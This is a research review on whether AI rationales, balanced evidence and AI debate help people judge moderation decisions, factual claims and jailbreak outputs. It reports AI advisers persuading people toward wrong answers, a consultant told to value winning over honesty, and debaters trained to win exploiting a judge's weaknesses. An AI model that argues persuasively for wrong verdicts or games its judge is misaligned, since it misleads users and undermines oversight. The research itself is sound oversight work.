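In a second experiment, 447 people worked on income predictions and 397 on reoffending predictions. The selected analyses reduced overreliance compared with every other way of giving AI advice, and improved accuracy in most comparisons. Readers saw fewer analyses, about three per income prediction instead of five. This explains at most part of the benefit, because people given the algorithm's selections still made better decisions than other groups shown the same number.

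The algorithm's choice of analyses explains most of this. On income predictions, 51% of the selected analyses supported the recommendation when it was right, but only 21% did so when it was wrong. People caught more errors because the system showed them mainly objections when it estimated that the recommendation was probably wrong. They may have weighed the objections well, but the selection itself steered them towards accepting or rejecting the recommendation. The method works only if the system already has a better estimate than the recommendation it is explaining.

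Li and colleagues warn that the same method could push people towards any decision its operator preferred. A platform that wanted fewer reversals could set the original verdict as the target and show reviewers whichever true statements best supported it. Someone appealing could not tell from the statements what the platform had left out.

Showing explanations selectively can also help with the opposite problem, when people reject good advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust was low reduced underreliance in those cases by 13% to 31%. In one task, showing these explanations every time increased underreliance among users with low trust, possibly because they had by then seen too many misleading ones.

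### People judging harmful content

The three studies of harmful content are the closest to a moderator's work, but they are older and used weaker models or explanations prepared in advance. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,400 people online to rate 100 tweets for *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. GPT-3 wrote reasons why each tweet was hateful and reasons why it wasn't, whatever the correct label. Reading these reasons led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. Showing both sets of reasons together could reduce these errors.

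One tweet told its reader to ban the Nazis before worrying about what the author was tweeting. Three people who saw no explanation rated its hatefulness 2, 2 and 4 out of 5. Three others read an explanation that it was hateful because it played down Nazi ideology, and rated it 4, 1 and 4. Another three read that it only suggested banning Nazis, and rated it 2, 1 and 1. Three ratings per group are too few to prove much, but the example shows how an explanation can persuade people even when they can read the whole tweet. The first explanation is a poor reading of the tweet, and the people who saw it could have checked it against the text.

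The 20% figure is evidence that reasons can sway untrained readers on borderline posts. It is not an estimate of how often a real classifier's rationales would mislead people, because GPT-3 had to argue whichever side the researchers assigned and the original annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets.

Professional moderators seem harder to sway. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts appeared without an explanation, a third with the rule they supposedly broke, and a third with tags on the phrases that supposedly broke it, such as the target and the dehumanising comparison. In each set, 10% of the posts broke no rule and another 10% broke a rule but were assigned the wrong explanation.

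The stated rule made no difference to speed, but the tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual time. Neither format changed accuracy significantly, even on the posts with errors. These moderators already knew the policy, and 80% of them said they looked at the stated rule only when in doubt, so they probably had little need for it. The tags would help no more with the bus post than plain highlighting does, because they also mark only the insult.

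Google's pilot had the reverse result, with better accuracy and no significant change in time. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot, which ran for two weeks on a live queue of user reports covering more than 20 policies. A language model judged each item, and the system highlighted the keywords the model picked out to explain its verdict. Across more than 500 items, raters' recall (the share of violations they caught) rose by 9 percentage points compared with the previous two weeks, and their precision (the share of their flags that were correct) rose by 11 points.

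A rise in both suggests that raters weren't simply flagging more. It is also some evidence that they weren't blindly copying the model. For this queue, Google had simplified the policies in the model's prompt to catch as many violations as possible, even if that meant more false flags, so raters who copied the model would probably have lost precision. But the raters had volunteered for the feature, and they were compared with their own earlier work on different items, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. Thomas and colleagues list biasing raters towards the model as a risk, and they did not report results separately for items the model got wrong.

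The difference from Snapchat may be due to what each group of raters found hard. Roughly 90% of the reports in Google's queue were unfounded, and a rater checking for violations of 20 policies can easily miss a phrase, which highlighting helps prevent. The Snapchat moderators judged posts only for hate speech, and most of the posts broke the rules, so they may have had less to search for and more to gain in speed.

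### Checking a reason against a rule

Across these studies, explanations worked best when readers could check them. The law-school questions included the argument being explained, and DeepMind's raters had quotations to compare with the sentence. Readers of the income predictions had nothing similar to check against. Even when people can check an explanation, they may not, because a good explanation makes checking feel less necessary.

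Difficulty matters because it determines how well readers can use what they already know to check a rationale. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people knew nothing that would help them reject a wrong answer. The Snapchat moderators knew the policy well and showed no sign of being misled. The person who wrote the bus post knows who said the words, and may even welcome a wrong rationale because it identifies the mistake. A reviewer who reads the same rationale before the post may already be looking for the insult when they reach the quotation marks.

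The AI's error rate affects how much its wrong answers count towards overall accuracy. It may also change how people behave, since those who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. Theta was wrong half the time, the law-school model was wrong 40% of the time, and the Snapchat study's simulated model gave a wrong verdict on 10% of posts. So it is not safe to apply the acceptance rates from any of these experiments to a guard model that is right 95% of the time.

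Safety rules fall somewhere between the law-school questions and the income predictions in how easily a reader can check a rationale. A rationale for removing the bus post makes a claim about the text, that the author compares immigrants to vermin, which a reader can check in seconds. It also makes a claim about the rule. If H2 exempts quotations that condemn the insult, and the reader has H2 on the screen, that claim is easy to check too. But suppose the rationale is that the post repeats a slur without *enough* condemnation. The reader can see the one sentence of condemnation and still not know whether it is enough. Since neither the post nor the rule settles the question, the reader may accept a confident rationale without being able to check it.

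This also makes overreliance harder to measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that overreliance is difficult to detect without a clear benchmark for a correct answer. In an experiment on safety rules, researchers have to decide which verdicts are wrong before they can count how many people corrected. Suppose three annotators split two to one on a post, and the researchers treat the majority's label as correct. A reader whom the rationale persuades to side with the minority then counts as misled, although the minority may have read the rule more carefully. Researchers could reduce this problem by reporting results for clear and disputed cases separately.

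For clear cases, the results support showing a reviewer the full post and the exact rule, including any exemptions, before the model's argument. The reviewer can then form a view and use the rationale to check for anything they missed. For disputed cases, the post and the rule don't contain the answer, so the reviewer needs previous decisions on similar posts, or someone with the authority to decide what "enough" means.

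## One rationale or arguments on both sides: an experiment on reporting illegal posts

People who report a post are also contesting a decision, because the platform has so far left the post up. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of AI help for people who report illegal posts under European law. One gave a single answer with a rationale, and the other gave arguments for and against several answers. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right law far more often than people who saw a single rationale, but the reasons they wrote for their choice were no better.

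### What the law asks of a report

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other services that host users' content to let anyone report illegal content. The version in force since 17 February 2024, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 16 Notice and action mechanisms*, requires reporting tools to be "easy to access and user-friendly" and to help people submit precise, well-substantiated reports. According to Sekwenz and colleagues' summary, a report must include the content's web address, the reporter's identity, a statement of good faith and a "sufficiently substantiated explanation of the reasons".

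That last item takes some legal work. Facebook's form for Germany lists 22 legal provisions, from incitement to hatred to forgery of data, plus "something else". Someone certain that a post is vile still has to decide which law it breaks. The form may soon be easier to use. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (November 2026), Meta, Facebook's owner, has four months to carry out promises that are now legally binding. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) quotes the EU's tech chief as saying that people will no longer need to click "up to 20 times" to flag illegal content. Fewer clicks will help, but people will still have to work out which provision applies and what to write.

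### Evidence without a recommendation

The experiment's for-and-against interface is based on an idea called evaluative AI. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) introduces the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives you an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. Most AI advice resembles Bluster's. Even an explanation of why the answer is A and not B usually gives only the evidence for A and against B.

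An evaluative system can narrow down the options without recommending one. Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three likely conditions out of seven. The doctor chooses which to explore and sees the features that count for and against it. The argument for this design is that skilled people already decide in a similar way, by forming a few hypotheses from intuition and then looking for evidence. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, the best performers jumped to an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who kept an open mind about every option did little better than those who fixated on one. It seems to me that this supports showing people the evidence against their preferred option more than it supports showing them every argument at once.

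Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. Reporting an illegal post fits this description fairly well, but working through a moderator's queue does not, and Miller accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. Miller also admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence probably takes more effort than reading a recommendation.

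### Two illegal posts and three kinds of wrong advice

Sekwenz and colleagues recruited people in Germany through an online research panel and assigned 150 to each of three interfaces. Every participant looked through a simulated feed of ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. Each illegal post displayed a prohibited symbol, incited crime, incited hatred or offered drugs for sale. To report a post, participants chose a legal provision, marked the elements of the offence and the evidence for them in the post, and recommended what the platform should do. They earned a bonus for correct choices and good explanations.

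All three interfaces listed the same provisions. One gave no AI help. The single-rationale interface highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it. The for-and-against interface let people inspect arguments for and against the candidate provisions, without highlighting any of them.

The AI's advice was right for one of the two illegal posts and wrong for the other. The researchers planted three kinds of error. One post calls refugees an infestation and demands that someone get them out. The correct provision for this post is incitement to hatred, section 130 of the German Criminal Code.

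| Planted error | Example of the wrong provision | How it relates to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | Public incitement to crime (section 111) | Close enough to be plausible, since the post demands action |
| Overbroad | Defamation of religions (section 166) | Related, but stretches the law to cover something else |
| Out-of-scope | Forgery of data (section 269) | Irrelevant |

The same errors were less obvious in the for-and-against interface. It gave no verdict, but the wrong provision had stronger supporting arguments than the other provisions, many of which had only minimal or placeholder text. This makes readers' success at resisting the errors more impressive, but it also means that the experiment did not test a balanced set of arguments.

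### Who chose the right provision

| | Single rationale | For-and-against arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision chosen when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right provision chosen when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, 111 of the 150 people given arguments for and against chose the right provision (a recovery rate of 74%), compared with 69 of the 150 given a single rationale (46%). The 28-point gap is large by the standards of the earlier experiments on rationales.

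The gap depended on the kind of error. Sekwenz and colleagues report it as an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of choosing the right provision divided by the chance of choosing a wrong one, and the ratio compares the odds under the two interfaces. Their headline figure is 10.96, but this applies only to near-miss errors. The overall percentages give a ratio of about 3.3. To get the ratio for another kind of error, the near-miss figure has to be multiplied by the model's adjustment for that kind:

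Overbroad: 10.96 × 0.40 ≈ 4.4

Out-of-scope: 10.96 × 0.07 ≈ 0.8

A ratio of 1 means no difference. Sekwenz and colleagues write that the for-and-against interface had an advantage for every kind of error, but their model shows no advantage for out-of-scope errors. This is unsurprising, because people hardly need a counterargument to see that a post about refugees isn't data forgery. With a single rationale, the odds of choosing the right provision were about ten times as high for out-of-scope errors as for near-misses.

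The researchers also scored how wrong each choice was, from 0 for the right provision to 3 for an irrelevant one. The for-and-against interface lowered these scores after near-miss and overbroad errors, but again not after out-of-scope errors.

When the AI was right, the single rationale did slightly better, though the difference was not significant. That doesn't mean the two interfaces were equally good. The researchers had set five percentage points as the largest difference they would treat as negligible, and the observed gap was 4.7, so they could not rule out a true gap of more than five. If the observed percentages are taken at face value and the AI is right in a share p of cases, the for-and-against interface leads to more correct choices when

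0.820p + 0.740(1 − p) > 0.867p + 0.460(1 − p)

which holds when p is below about 0.86. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the single rationale would come out slightly ahead. The threshold is rough, because the 4.7-point gap could easily be chance and people may behave differently when errors are rare.

The difference in time was also borderline, significant on one test and just short of significance on another. Half a minute matters little to someone who occasionally reports a post, but it would matter a great deal to professional moderators, since the Snapchat moderators in Calabrese and colleagues' experiment took only about 18 seconds per post.

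Two features of the design limit what the accuracy figures show. Sekwenz and colleagues compared accuracy only between the two AI interfaces, not with the group without AI. The for-and-against arguments may have helped people find the right provision, or the single rationale may have drawn them away from one they would have found alone. The two illegal posts that each person saw were variants of the same case, so the same provision was correct for both. Because the order of right and wrong advice varied, many participants had seen the correct answer, with arguments for it, shortly before the AI gave them a wrong one. This applied to both interfaces, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it may have raised both recovery rates.

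The experiment also can't show whether either interface leads people to report acceptable posts, because the researchers excluded participants for reporting harmless posts like the bus post. They dropped 39 of the 489 people they recruited, either for this reason or for technical problems.

### A correct choice without a better reason

Two trained coders rated people's written reasons from 1 to 5 on four scales: how many elements of the offence they covered, how clear and proportionate they were, how deep the reasoning went, and their overall quality. The average ratings for the two AI interfaces differed by at most 0.07 points. People shown arguments for and against scored at most 0.17 points higher than people without AI. None of these differences was significant. The ratings don't support the claim in Sekwenz and colleagues' abstract that a single rationale can make people's reasons worse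 than having no AI help. If anything, people without AI scored slightly lower.

Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that seeing arguments for and against helps people revise a choice but not build an argument. They also note that the form asked everyone to mark the elements of the offence and the evidence, which may have improved the reasons people gave in all three groups.

The ratings may also have been poor at detecting when people cited the wrong law. With a single rationale, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 46.0% when the AI was wrong, but the ratings of people's reasons did not fall measurably. The coders' instructions include a sample note about a participant who confused incitement to crime with incitement to hatred but gave detailed reasoning, so an explanation could apparently count as good even if it relied on the wrong law.

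Contesting a decision requires both a correct choice and a reason for it. Suppose someone reports the refugee post, correctly selects incitement to hatred and writes only "this is racist". The reviewer then has to work out the case for removal without help, and a reviewer who disagrees has no argument to answer. A useful reason would identify the group, quote the words that degrade it, and explain why they incite hatred rather than merely offend.

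Written reasons also help a reviewer catch a bad report. Someone might report the bus post for incitement to hatred, quote "immigrants are vermin" and explain why those words dehumanise a group. The explanation would be correct, but the reviewer could see that it leaves out who said the words. The reviewer could not see that omission if the reporter had only selected a provision.

Sekwenz and colleagues propose helping reporters write their reasons, for example with prompts that point out missing elements or evidence, without having an AI compose the argument. They have not tested this. It seems preferable to letting the AI write the reason. An AI-written reason would probably earn higher ratings, but the reviewer might learn more from it about the AI's view than about what the reporter knows.

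The for-and-against interface did not make people's recommended penalties milder either. When the AI made an overbroad error, 91.7% of people with for-and-against arguments recommended a severe action, such as removing the post or suspending the account, compared with 81.5% of people with a single rationale. The researchers had predicted the opposite, but the difference was not significant, and only 102 people saw this kind of error. I would give this difference little weight, because the posts were illegal, and wanting to remove an illegal post is not excessive even if the AI named the wrong law.

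A related measure has the same problem. After out-of-scope errors, Sekwenz and colleagues counted people as misrouting a report unless they marked the case as out of scope. By this measure, everyone shown arguments for and against misrouted the report, including those who had chosen the right provision. The researchers attribute this result to the measure or the interface.

### Removing the answer or adding the arguments

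The for-and-against interface added arguments about other provisions to the single-rationale interface and removed the highlighted answer. Either change could explain the 28-point gap. Separating their effects would take two more groups, one that sees the rationale without the answer and one that sees the answer along with arguments for every option. Other researchers have tested similar combinations on tasks unrelated to illegal content.

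Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong on half of the 12 questions. Its evidence was a set of weights showing how much each feature, such as the house's age, counted for or against a price range.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
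|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and the evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all three options, with no answer | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the AI's answer reduced agreement with wrong predictions by almost 20 points, and adding evidence on the other options reduced it by only one more. The added evidence helped mainly when the AI was right. People who saw evidence without knowing which answer it supported often ignored it and relied on their own judgement, so they disagreed with many correct predictions. Showing evidence on all three options restored most of the lost agreement.

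If reporting works the same way, most of the 28-point gap comes from removing the highlighted provision, while the arguments kept people from doing much worse when the AI was right. But estimating house prices is very different from reporting posts, and the participants compared weights instead of reading prose. Seeing evidence on every option didn't always prevent mistakes, either. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. Everyone who saw evidence on all the options chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

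Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tried leaving the answer in place and adding tools to explore alternatives. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The researchers measured how much evidence people needed before they said yes:

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false themes that the person accepts, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means the person accepts themes on weaker evidence. Compared with people who had no AI, those who saw only a recommendation had a c 0.19 lower, and those who could also explore alternatives had a c 0.21 lower. For people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, c did not differ significantly from the no-AI group's.

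So being able to consider alternatives did not undo the effect of the recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and people without a recommendation took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. The experiment shows that a recommendation changes the kind of mistake people make, but not that removing the recommendation reduces mistakes.

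Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from evaluative AI. The 375 participants, also in Germany, estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. Their estimates were scored by average squared error, where 0 is perfect and always guessing 50% gives 0.25. People who could click to see evidence for and against had the worst average, 0.230, and people who saw only a recommendation had the best, 0.173. The differences between the groups were not significant, so they are not evidence that the format does harm. Only 62.6% of the people who had to click for the evidence did so in every round.

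The task may explain some of the disagreement, since income predictions are hard to check against the evidence. Even so, removing the highlighted answer is better supported than adding the arguments. A platform trying to reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions could start by not preselecting a provision, which takes almost no work.

### From the person who reports to the person whose post was flagged

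The participants in this experiment began without a view of which law applied, and a wrong suggestion could easily give them one. The person who wrote the bus post, by contrast, already believes the flag is wrong and doesn't have to choose among 22 provisions, because the platform has named rule H2. Arguments for and against applying H2 might still help by showing the writer that the rule exempts quotations, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that the writer would then produce a better appeal.

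The results on accuracy probably apply better to the reviewer who hears the appeal. Like the participants, a reviewer comes to the post without a settled view, but reviewers see many more cases. Each participant saw only one planted error, so the experiment can't show what happens after someone has caught several or has gone weeks without noticing any. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who saw recommendations, with or without an explanation, needed less evidence in the last ten puzzles than in the first ten. Overreliance might therefore grow with use, and testing each person on a single error would then underestimate it.

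Sekwenz and colleagues suggest saving for-and-against arguments for cases where the AI is unsure or where the user's choice conflicts with its suggestion. The AI's confidence may be a poor signal, since most of the MiniMax errors that Wang and Song recorded came with high confidence. Conflict between the user and the AI looks like a better signal, though using it requires the person to choose before seeing any advice. The system can then show the strongest evidence against that choice, which is what the best of the trainee anaesthetists looked for on their own.

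## Two AIs arguing before a human judge

In an AI debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question and reply to each other, and a person decides which is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it on claims about science and technology. In both experiments, people were more accurate after a debate than before it, while people who heard from a single AI adviser did not improve. The difference arose because people who read debates gave up fewer right answers, not because they corrected more wrong ones.

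### How debate and consultancy work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If one debater makes a false claim, the other has a reason to expose it, so the judge can follow the exchange instead of working out the answer alone.

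Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge questions it before deciding. They assign the model's answer at random, so it argues for the wrong one about half the time. A guard model that gives a rationale is a little like a consultant, except that it argues for a verdict it reached itself and the reader usually can't ask it questions.

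In the first experiments with human judges, in 2022, Alicia Parrish's group found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions when they lacked full access to the text, as Carro and colleagues recount. Julian Michael's group had better results in 2023 with debaters who could read a text hidden from the judge. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, where many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). In 2024 Akbir Khan's group reported that non-expert human judges reached up to 88% accuracy in a similar set-up. None of these judges had a personal stake in the answer, whereas many people already have views about COVID-19.

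### People who already had a view

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the US and chose 68 with clear views on COVID-19 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones, which even someone who believes that masks work could get wrong.

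Judges first said whether they thought the claim was true and how confident they were. They then had three rounds with two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and could ask questions. The models could cite reliable sources and misinformation, but judges saw only what the models cited. The consultant was told that winning mattered more than complete honesty.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
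|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Sceptics improved in both formats, and their final scores in the two did not differ significantly. Mainstream judges, however, did worse with a consultant. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics in the same position. Agreeing with the scientific consensus in general evidently did little to protect them from being misled on particular claims.

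Debate also helped people who were at least 70% confident at the start keep their right answers. They abandoned 13.1% of their right answers after a debate and 26.7% after a consultancy. But when they were wrong, debate changed their minds only a third of the time, compared with 41.9% for consultancy, though that difference could be due to chance.

Debate improved people's calibration, meaning how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the same average squared error that Kornowicz used. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. After talking to a consultant, people would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

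Rahman and colleagues did not assign judges to the two formats at random, which seriously weakens the comparison. All 68 judges took part in consultancies, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of the ten-point gap in final accuracy could be due to the debate judges being more careful and more practised.

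### How often people gave up a right answer

Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate or consultancy, so practice could not affect the results. They kept data from 507 people across five versions of the experiment. Of these people, 92 judged a debate on the claim they were asked about and 80 took part in a consultancy. The claims came from ten subjects that most people know little about, including mirror molecules, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, for example that the US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them and then gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant.

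Accuracy rose significantly after debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but fell slightly after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Confidence rose in both groups, but it rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The debate group started well below 50% accuracy, so it had more wrong answers to correct. A fairer comparison separates people who started with the right answer from those who started with the wrong one. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the two papers.

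| Experiment and format | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| COVID-19, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Science, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Science, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |

After the science consultancies, people gave up right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, as they would if they switched at random. After debates, people were about three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one, but they corrected no more of their wrong answers than people who had a consultant. The 4 in 38 figure is also imprecise, and the true rate could easily be 5% or 20%.

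Some of the difference in the science experiment may come from the format, because judges in the debate group read a finished transcript while those in the consultancy group exchanged messages with the consultant. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

Debate had no consistent effect on AI judges. The researchers chose judges weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks. When they gave these models no initial belief, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. The contrast in the paper's title refers to improvement after debate, although GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 still ended up far more accurate than the human judges. Their training data probably included many of the facts, so they had less to learn from a debate.

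Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups of people judge better than individuals. They put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The accuracy of these votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate before giving a final answer. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. A platform that sends an appeal to three reviewers might therefore want to collect their votes before they discuss it.

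### Does the more persuasive side win?

A common objection to debate is that it rewards persuasive skill, which a model can have without being right. Even a single AI adviser can persuade people of wrong answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. An AI then argued against the correct answer each student was most confident in. Students switched to the AI's wrong answer in 42% of conversations, compared with 17% when the AI stated that answer without giving reasons.

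In another of their experiments, AI advisers persuaded people 78% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 63% when arguing for a false one. For human advisers the figures were 65% and 33%. Arguing for a false answer seems to have reduced the AI advisers' success less (by 15 points, compared with 32 for humans), but the difference between these drops was not significant.

People also failed to learn which advisers to distrust unless someone told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people in 48% of conversations, compared with 38% for one that had been right four times, a difference that could be due to chance. This matters for moderators, who may never find out which of their decisions were mistakes.

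Debate is supposed to solve the problem by giving each side an equally skilled opponent, and the table of abandoned answers suggests that this partly works. In the COVID-19 debates, the models also relied mostly on evidence. Two language models that rated the transcripts detected the use of conflicting evidence as a persuasive strategy in about two thirds of debates, and emotional appeals were rare. Khan's group found that making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. Jones and colleagues found that the truth had some advantage even without an opponent. On questions where students started out confident and got no feedback, an AI persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Correct answers had no such advantage when they were stated without an argument, so the arguments seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

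However, the two human experiments each used the same model for both sides, and neither trained the debaters to win. A platform might pair a small guard model's rationale with a critique from a much stronger model, and the critique could win on fluency alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used an AI judge, warns that debaters trained to win will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the training restricts them. They may not have to lie to do so. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can change how a judge interprets it.

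### From factual claims to safety verdicts

A critique of a safety verdict does part of what a second debater does. A reviewer who reads only the rationale for removing the bus post is much like a judge with a consultant. The critique gives the reviewer a ground for objecting and points to H2's exemption for quotations. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI explanations in general, with a language model acting as devil's advocate and looking for weaknesses in them. The paper does not test this proposal, and it notes that in earlier research people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best helped them catch AI errors.

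The experiments suggest that critiques would be most useful to a reviewer who has correctly judged a post acceptable and then reads a confident rationale for removing it. In the COVID-19 consultancies, half of the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it when the consultant argued for the wrong one. But judges in both experiments committed to an answer before they heard any arguments, which a reviewer may not do.

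A single critique is also shorter than the debates that worked. It is closer to the one-turn debates in Parrish's experiments, which did not help, although those judges could not read the whole text and a reviewer can read all of a short post. The COVID-19 sessions lasted about 11 minutes each, far longer than the Snapchat moderators spent on a post, so full debates are practical only for a few cases, such as appeals.

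Appeals are also where debate is more likely to improve accuracy. In the COVID-19 experiment, people were right 83.9% of the time after hearing a consultant who was right, and 37.4% after hearing one who was wrong. If an adviser is right in a share p of cases, a single argument leads to more correct answers than debate when

0.839p + 0.374(1 − p) > 0.701

which holds when p is above about 0.70. A guard model could easily be above that threshold across all its flags but below it among the flags that people appeal. The threshold is only a rough guide.

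All of this assumes that there is a right answer, as there is to whether the US banned supersonic passenger flights or whether H2 exempts quotations. Many safety rulings depend instead on where a rule's boundary lies. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes annotators who disagreed about chatbots that deflect a user's offensive remark without objecting to it. These replies were safe according to the reference labels, but some annotators saw them as quietly accepting the remark, and the policy did not settle the matter. Two debaters could argue opposite sides of that case well without either saying anything false.

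One way to identify such cases is to measure how much people disagree about them. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, score a rule's ambiguity on a particular case as

d = 4x(1 − x)

where x is, in the simplest version, the share of people who think the rule permits the case. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. If nine in ten reviewers think that H2 permits the bus post, d is 0.36. If the post had only hinted at disapproval and reviewers split evenly, d would be 1, and a debate's winner could not be called correct in the way that the science experiment's answers were.

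Persuasive skill may matter more in these cases, because the judge has less to check the arguments against. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an earlier paper from Carro's group, had models debate subjective questions before AI judges. The models persuaded the judges more often when they argued for their own view, even though the judges rated arguments against that view as higher quality. If the same happened with a disputed rule, the outcome could depend on which side the debating model already favoured.

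A debate could still help by showing exactly what the two sides disagree about, such as whether one sentence of condemnation is enough. A platform could also require both debaters to cite its earlier rulings on similar posts. An opponent can check whether those rulings exist and what they decided. The reviewer would still have to decide which earlier post the new one most resembles, and no experiment has tested whether debate helps with that.

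## Safety judges made of several arguing models

Some safety classifiers have several language models, or several copies of one, argue about an item before another gives the verdict. Their designers present the arguments as a record that makes the verdict interpretable. Because the judge reads the arguments before deciding, they can reveal more about the decision than a rationale written afterwards. But a person assessed the reasoning of only one of the three systems below, and none of the designers showed a transcript to someone whose content their system had judged.

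### One chatbot reply before a critic, a defender and a judge

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, built a judge for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot break its safety rules. The system reads the chatbot's reply and scores how unsafe it is. Suppose a user who is writing a crime novel asks for a phone call in which a swindler poses as a bank employee, and the chatbot writes the scene. (The scene and the arguments about it are invented, but the steps are the system's own.)

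The system first checks whether the reply is a refusal. It passes a reply as safe if it has fewer than 20 characters, or if it is short and contains words such as "sorry" or "cannot". A language model screens the rest. The swindler's scene is not a refusal, so the system prepares it for debate. It deletes passages that repeat the user's request and can remove meaningless strings of characters, which some jailbreaks use as cover. It then picks five aspects of safety that fit the case, such as fraud or harm to vulnerable people. The critic, the defender and the judge all use these five, which helps keep small models on topic.

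The critic writes first. It might argue that the swindler's lines would work as a script for a real call, and rate the reply "rather unsafe". The defender answers with other readings or missing context and gives its own rating. It might point out that the scene never explains how to get money out of the account. In the next round, the critic might reply that a fraudster needs only the first half of the call. The debate stops early if both sides give the same rating or if one starts repeating an earlier turn.

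The judge reads the whole exchange and writes an explanation with a score from 1 to 10. No formula combines the two debaters' ratings, so the judge's score can match either one or fall between them. A 5 or 6, which would suit this scene, means the reply shows some signs of harm but gives incomplete help, while a 9 or 10 means it gives direct and detailed help. The system derives its yes-or-no verdict from the score.

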